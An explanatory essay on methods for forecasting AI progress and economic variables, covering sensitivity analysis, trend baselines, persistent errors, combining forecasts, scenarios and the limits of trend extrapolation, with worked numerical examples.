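Forecasts of how fast AI will speed up its own development differ by years, partly because forecasters feed different numbers into similar models. A forecaster can see how much these numbers matter by running a model with every plausible value instead of a single best guess. Suppose effective compute has to grow a million-fold before AI reaches some milestone. If it grows 5-fold a year, the milestone is 8.6 years away. But annual growth could be anywhere from 3-fold to 8-fold, and the required increase could be anywhere from 10<sup>4</sup>-fold to 10<sup>8</sup>-fold. The table shows the resulting wait in years.

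| Gap to close | 3-fold growth | 5-fold growth | 8-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>4</sup> | 8.4 | 5.7 | 4.4 |
| 10<sup>6</sup> | 12.6 | 8.6 | 6.6 |
| 10<sup>8</sup> | 16.8 | 11.4 | 8.9 |

A sensitivity analysis changes one input at a time and holds the others at their middle values. Here, varying the growth rate moves the date by 6.0 years, from 6.6 to 12.6, and varying the gap moves it by 5.7 years, from 5.7 to 11.4. The two inputs matter about equally, although the range for the gap spans a factor of 10,000 and the range for growth spans less than a factor of three.

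Forecasters should study whichever input would narrow the range of dates most for the effort. Records of past training runs might narrow the growth rate to between 4-fold and 6-fold, which would cut the spread of dates from 6.0 years to 2.3. To gain as much by studying the gap, forecasters would have to reduce their uncertainty about it from a factor of 10,000 to a factor of about 40, which is hard because nobody has built the AI whose needs they would be estimating. Cotra nevertheless put most of the work in Biological Anchors into the gap.

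Changing one input at a time misses the effect of combinations. With both slow growth and a large gap, the forecast is 16.8 years, longer than with either alone, so running all the combinations or thousands of random draws is better. Neither method accounts for an input the forecaster left out, such as a shortage of money or electricity that slows growth partway.

Forecasters also choose ranges that are too narrow. In January 2026 Cotra put the 20th percentile for the year-end time horizon at about 15 hours and the 80th at about 40. By one estimate, horizons had been doubling every 3.5 months in 2025, and continuing at that pace would have given about 65 hours. When the recent pace differs from the long-run pace, a sensible range covers extrapolations of both.

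### A plain trend as the yardstick

A causal forecast is easier to judge when compared with a no-change forecast and an extension of the past trend, neither of which requires knowledge of causes. If it doesn't beat them over many attempts, knowing the causes isn't making the forecasts more accurate.

Experts often fail to forecast better than simple rules. The Forecasting Collaborative (2023), in *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*, asked teams of social scientists to predict a year of monthly changes in matters such as political polarisation and life satisfaction. On average, they were no more accurate than simple statistical rules or a sample of the general public. They did better when they used simpler models and relied on past data. Dudley and Magdaleno (2026), in *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting*,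 found that prediction markets, where people bet money on future events, forecast disease less accurately than simple rules.

Forecasters need to choose the trend they will compare a forecast against before they see the result, because choosing it afterward would make the test worthless. For the end of 2026, the long-run trend in time horizons gave just under 20 hours and the pace of 2025 gave 65, so a forecast of 40 hours would be above the first and below the second.

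Scoring also requires precise wording. Open Philanthropy gives an example from 1964, a forecast that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988. Nobody can grade it without deciding what counts as reliable. Vague wording is most often a problem in long-range forecasts, where forecasters also wait longest to learn from the result.

### Errors that keep going the same way

If errors are independent and equally likely to be high or low, five in a row will be all high or all low only one time in 16. A longer run is a strong sign that the forecaster has misjudged an effect size or missed a structural break.

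Separate errors are hard to count because one cause can make several forecasts wrong. The Bank of England forecasts inflation two years ahead every quarter, so a single shock can throw off eight forecasts in a row. Better language models similarly caused errors in several forecasts in the 2022 tournament. A forecaster should therefore count the causes of error rather than the questions missed.

Revisions give an earlier warning, because nobody has to wait for the outcome. Someone who already uses all the available information should revise up about as often as down, since a predictable revision is one they could make today. Between August 2021 and May 2022 the Bank raised its forecast for the peak of inflation three times in a row. By the second increase, there was reason to move further than the latest news alone seemed to justify. (A run of unlucky shocks would produce the same pattern,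 so this is a reason to look harder at the model and not proof that it is broken.)

Updating on fixed dates makes forecasters revisit their forecasts even when nothing dramatic has happened. *Predicting progress*, a study of a three-year tournament with 520 participants, offers indirect support. It reports that people who recognised the limits of their knowledge were more accurate, updated more often and set better ranges. This is a correlation, and the tournament did not test fixed dates.

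Updating forecasts on a schedule can also become a habit of making small adjustments, which Bernanke criticised as incrementalism. He recommended that the Bank's staff report large errors that unexpected changes in energy prices or interest rates don't explain, and meet the committee regularly to discuss whether the model needs to change. A forecaster working alone could write each new forecast before looking at the old one.

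Correcting for past errors can make the next forecast worse. Cotra's benchmark forecasts were too high for 2025 and too low for 2026, so lowering the 2026 forecasts to correct for the 2025 error would have made them less accurate.

### Combining forecasts

Each forecaster's error has a part that everyone shares and a part of their own. If the individual parts are independent, then

expected squared error of the average = shared error² + individual variance ÷ number of forecasters

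Averaging many forecasts removes almost all of their individual error but none of the error they share. If the shared error is 10 points and each person's own error is typically 20, one forecaster is typically off by 22 points, the average of ten by 12, and the average of a hundred by 10.2.

Averaging forecasts can help very little when forecasters make similar errors. During the surge in British inflation, the Bank of England and private forecasters made almost the same errors one year ahead, so averaging their forecasts would have left the typical error at about 4.6 percentage points. If their errors had been independent, averaging would have reduced it to about 3.3.

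A less accurate forecaster can therefore be worth including if its errors differ from the others' errors. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes an AI system that was less accurate than the prediction market consensus, but combining the two was more accurate than the consensus alone. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, 86% of the winners of an autumn 2025 tournament for forecasting programs combined several forecasts. Without the share among the losers, this is weaker evidence that combining forecasts helps.

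Averaging forecasts does not remove a bias that the forecasters share. *Wisdom of the silicon crowd* reports 1,007 forecasts from 12 language models on 31 yes-or-no questions. The average forecast was a 57% probability of yes, but only 14 of the questions (45%) resolved as yes. A forecaster who knows about such a bias can use earlier questions to correct for it, but only if the new questions are similar.

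The largest test of combined forecasts appeared in PNAS in October 2026. Dickerson, Gilead and colleagues at Tel Aviv University scored 1,014,122 forecasts from three prediction markets and Metaculus, covering ten years and twelve subjects. The forecasts were well calibrated, meaning that events given a 30% probability happened about 30% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities (discussed in Tabarrok 2026, *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*).

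Decker (2026), in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, replies that calibration is a weak standard. In a sport without draws, a market that gives every team a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated but useless. The Brier score distinguishes such a market from a useful one. It is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), so lower is better. The useless market scores 0.25, while a market that names each winner with certainty and is wrong 1% of the time scores 0.01, despite being slightly less well calibrated. Decker finds that, by this measure, prediction markets consistently beat the alternatives he tested, except for other sports betting markets. Dudley and Magdaleno's result for disease shows that this doesn't hold everywhere.

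The good average also hides errors in particular subjects. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026) reports that the forecasts overestimated the chances of events in war, diplomacy and technology, and underestimated them in elections. Recent errors about AI have mostly been underestimates, but technology questions probably also include many product launches and deadlines that slip. Even large errors about AI would barely affect the overall average. If 5,000 of a million forecasts were about AI and each was 30 points too low, the average would move by 0.15 points.

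Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, calls AI a forecasting anomaly, a field where techniques that work elsewhere break down. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. Some experts Alexander consulted see no anomaly, and one 5% event happening proves little, since one in twenty should. But Todd found that superforecasters, researchers and the public all underestimated AI progress over the same 18 months, so averaging their forecasts would have underestimated it too.

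### Scenarios

A scenario is a conditional forecast worked out in detail. Bernanke wants the Bank of England to prepare several in each forecasting round and publish some of them. The scenarios could compare paths for interest rates, show the effects of a shock to energy prices, or show what a policy would do if the Bank were wrong about how the economy works.

Hendry and Muellbauer argue in their Economics Observatory article that a scenario is "worse than useless" if it comes from a bad model whose equations shift when policy changes. They add that publishing many scenarios doesn't explain much, because at most one can match what happens. They would first test whether the model's equations stayed the same when policy changed in the past, then publish one or a few scenarios alongside a proper forecast.

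In August 2021 the Bank expected inflation of 2.6% at the end of 2022. Reruns of that forecast with the Bank's later model suggest that a scenario in which gas cost four times as much as markets expected would have given about 6.6%, or about 7.5% with the rise in other countries' export prices included. Inflation was 10.8%, so the scenario would have been wrong but still a very useful warning. The objection holds for forecasts two years ahead, because the Bank's model understated how prices feed into wages, and more scenarios from the same model would have repeated the error.

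Detail makes a scenario easier to grade. Lifland and Kokotajlo could estimate how far real progress lagged behind AI 2027 because the scenario included many numbers. But detail also makes the whole scenario less likely to come true. Ten independent details that are each 80% likely have only an 11% chance of all coming true, though a vivid scenario may feel more likely than a vague one.

A scenario can also mislead people choosing a policy if it shows what usually accompanies the policy rather than the policy's effect. For example, the economy might usually be weak after the opposition wins an election because voters often reject a government when the economy is already weak, even if the opposition does nothing to weaken it. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute is using the strategy game Freeciv to test whether AI systems can tell correlation from effect. In the game,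 researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what follows.

### Trend or causes?

The formula that Farmer and Lafond tested on technology costs gives a rough limit on how far ahead a trend can be trusted. When a forecast covers a longer period than the data behind it, error in the estimated growth rate adds more to the expected squared error than random shocks do. The faster trend in AI capabilities began in 2024, so it supports forecasts of about two years, if AI progress behaves like those technologies.

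Knowing the causes of a trend helps most when forecasting the very near or the distant future. In the very near term, a forecaster can often see a cause change before the outcome does, as when infections rise before deaths. Over the long term, a forecaster can use the causes to work out where a trend must end. For example, reinforcement learning's share of training compute is growing but can't pass 100%. But the forecaster can't tell from the causes how sharply the trend will bend before then.

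A new driver is harder to spot. Three signs of one appeared in 2024, though any one of them could have been chance. Reinforcement learning had been a tiny input and was growing fast, results came in above the old trend more than once, and the largest gains were in mathematics and programming, where reinforcement learning should help most.

Extrapolating a trend also requires a series of past scores, which doesn't exist for work that AI can't yet do at all. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, contrasts extrapolating past capabilities with reasoning from first principles about factors such as the resources the brain uses, the data available for a task and the cost of checking results. Erdil argues that forecasters need to understand what makes a task hard.

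An accurate trend may still measure the wrong thing. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on real work inside AI companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If horizons double every four months, a factor of 33 puts real work about 20 months behind. Naam finds that OpenAI's figure also grew more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October, so the lag is getting longer. Benchmark tasks are tidier than real work, so the gap is only weak evidence against the benchmark trend, but it is strong evidence against using that trend to forecast what AI will do in an office.

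Politics is even harder to forecast. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that forecasters earned their reputation on AI by extrapolating straight lines on logarithmic graphs, and that this method fails for politics, geopolitics and culture. Nardo's main example is Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021), which correctly predicted chatbots, AI agents and the approximate size of the largest training run of 2024. It also predicted a surge of AI propaganda and an internet divided into ideological camps, which mostly didn't happen. *AI 2027* was roughly on track about technology but wrongly predicted that China would centralise its AI laboratories by mid-2026.

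Two works involving the same forecaster are a small sample, but there is good reason to expect the pattern. Thousands of separate improvements add up to a smooth trend in AI ability, while a few people can decide whether the United States and China negotiate. The million forecasts in the PNAS study show that people can still put reasonable probabilities on narrow political questions, but they can't predict how the public will react to an AI disaster by extrapolating from past elections.

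This matters for technical forecasts too, because governments can restrict chips or pause development. The AI Futures Project assumes no deliberate slowdown when it estimates dates, so anyone using those dates to predict what will happen has to account for the chance that governments impose one.

### "The model is uncertain, so nothing will change"

Planning for a world much like today's because so many forecasts have failed still relies on a very precise forecast, that nothing will change. In the first table, this requires a growth rate of 1, which is below the forecaster's range of 3 to 8. Of the nine cases, three close the gap in under seven years, three take between eight and nine, and three take more than eleven.

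Doubt about the model should widen the forecast range at both ends. If growth could be anywhere from 2-fold to 20-fold a year, closing the million-fold gap would take between 4.6 and 19.9 years. A person who uses doubt only to push the date later implicitly assumes that all the errors go one way.

Uncertainty about a growth rate raises the average amount of change. Over five years, 3-fold annual growth gives a factor of 243, 5-fold gives 3,125 and 8-fold gives about 32,800. If the three rates are equally likely, the average is about 12,000, nearly four times the 5-fold result. This is a reason to prepare for the fastest growth if being unprepared would do serious harm, but not a reason to forecast it, because the 5-fold case is still the median.

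Sometimes a no-change forecast is the best available, as it was for exchange rates in the 1970s. Even then, it was typically off by 18% for the dollar-yen rate a year ahead, so a company that owed money in yen could not safely have planned on the rate staying the same.
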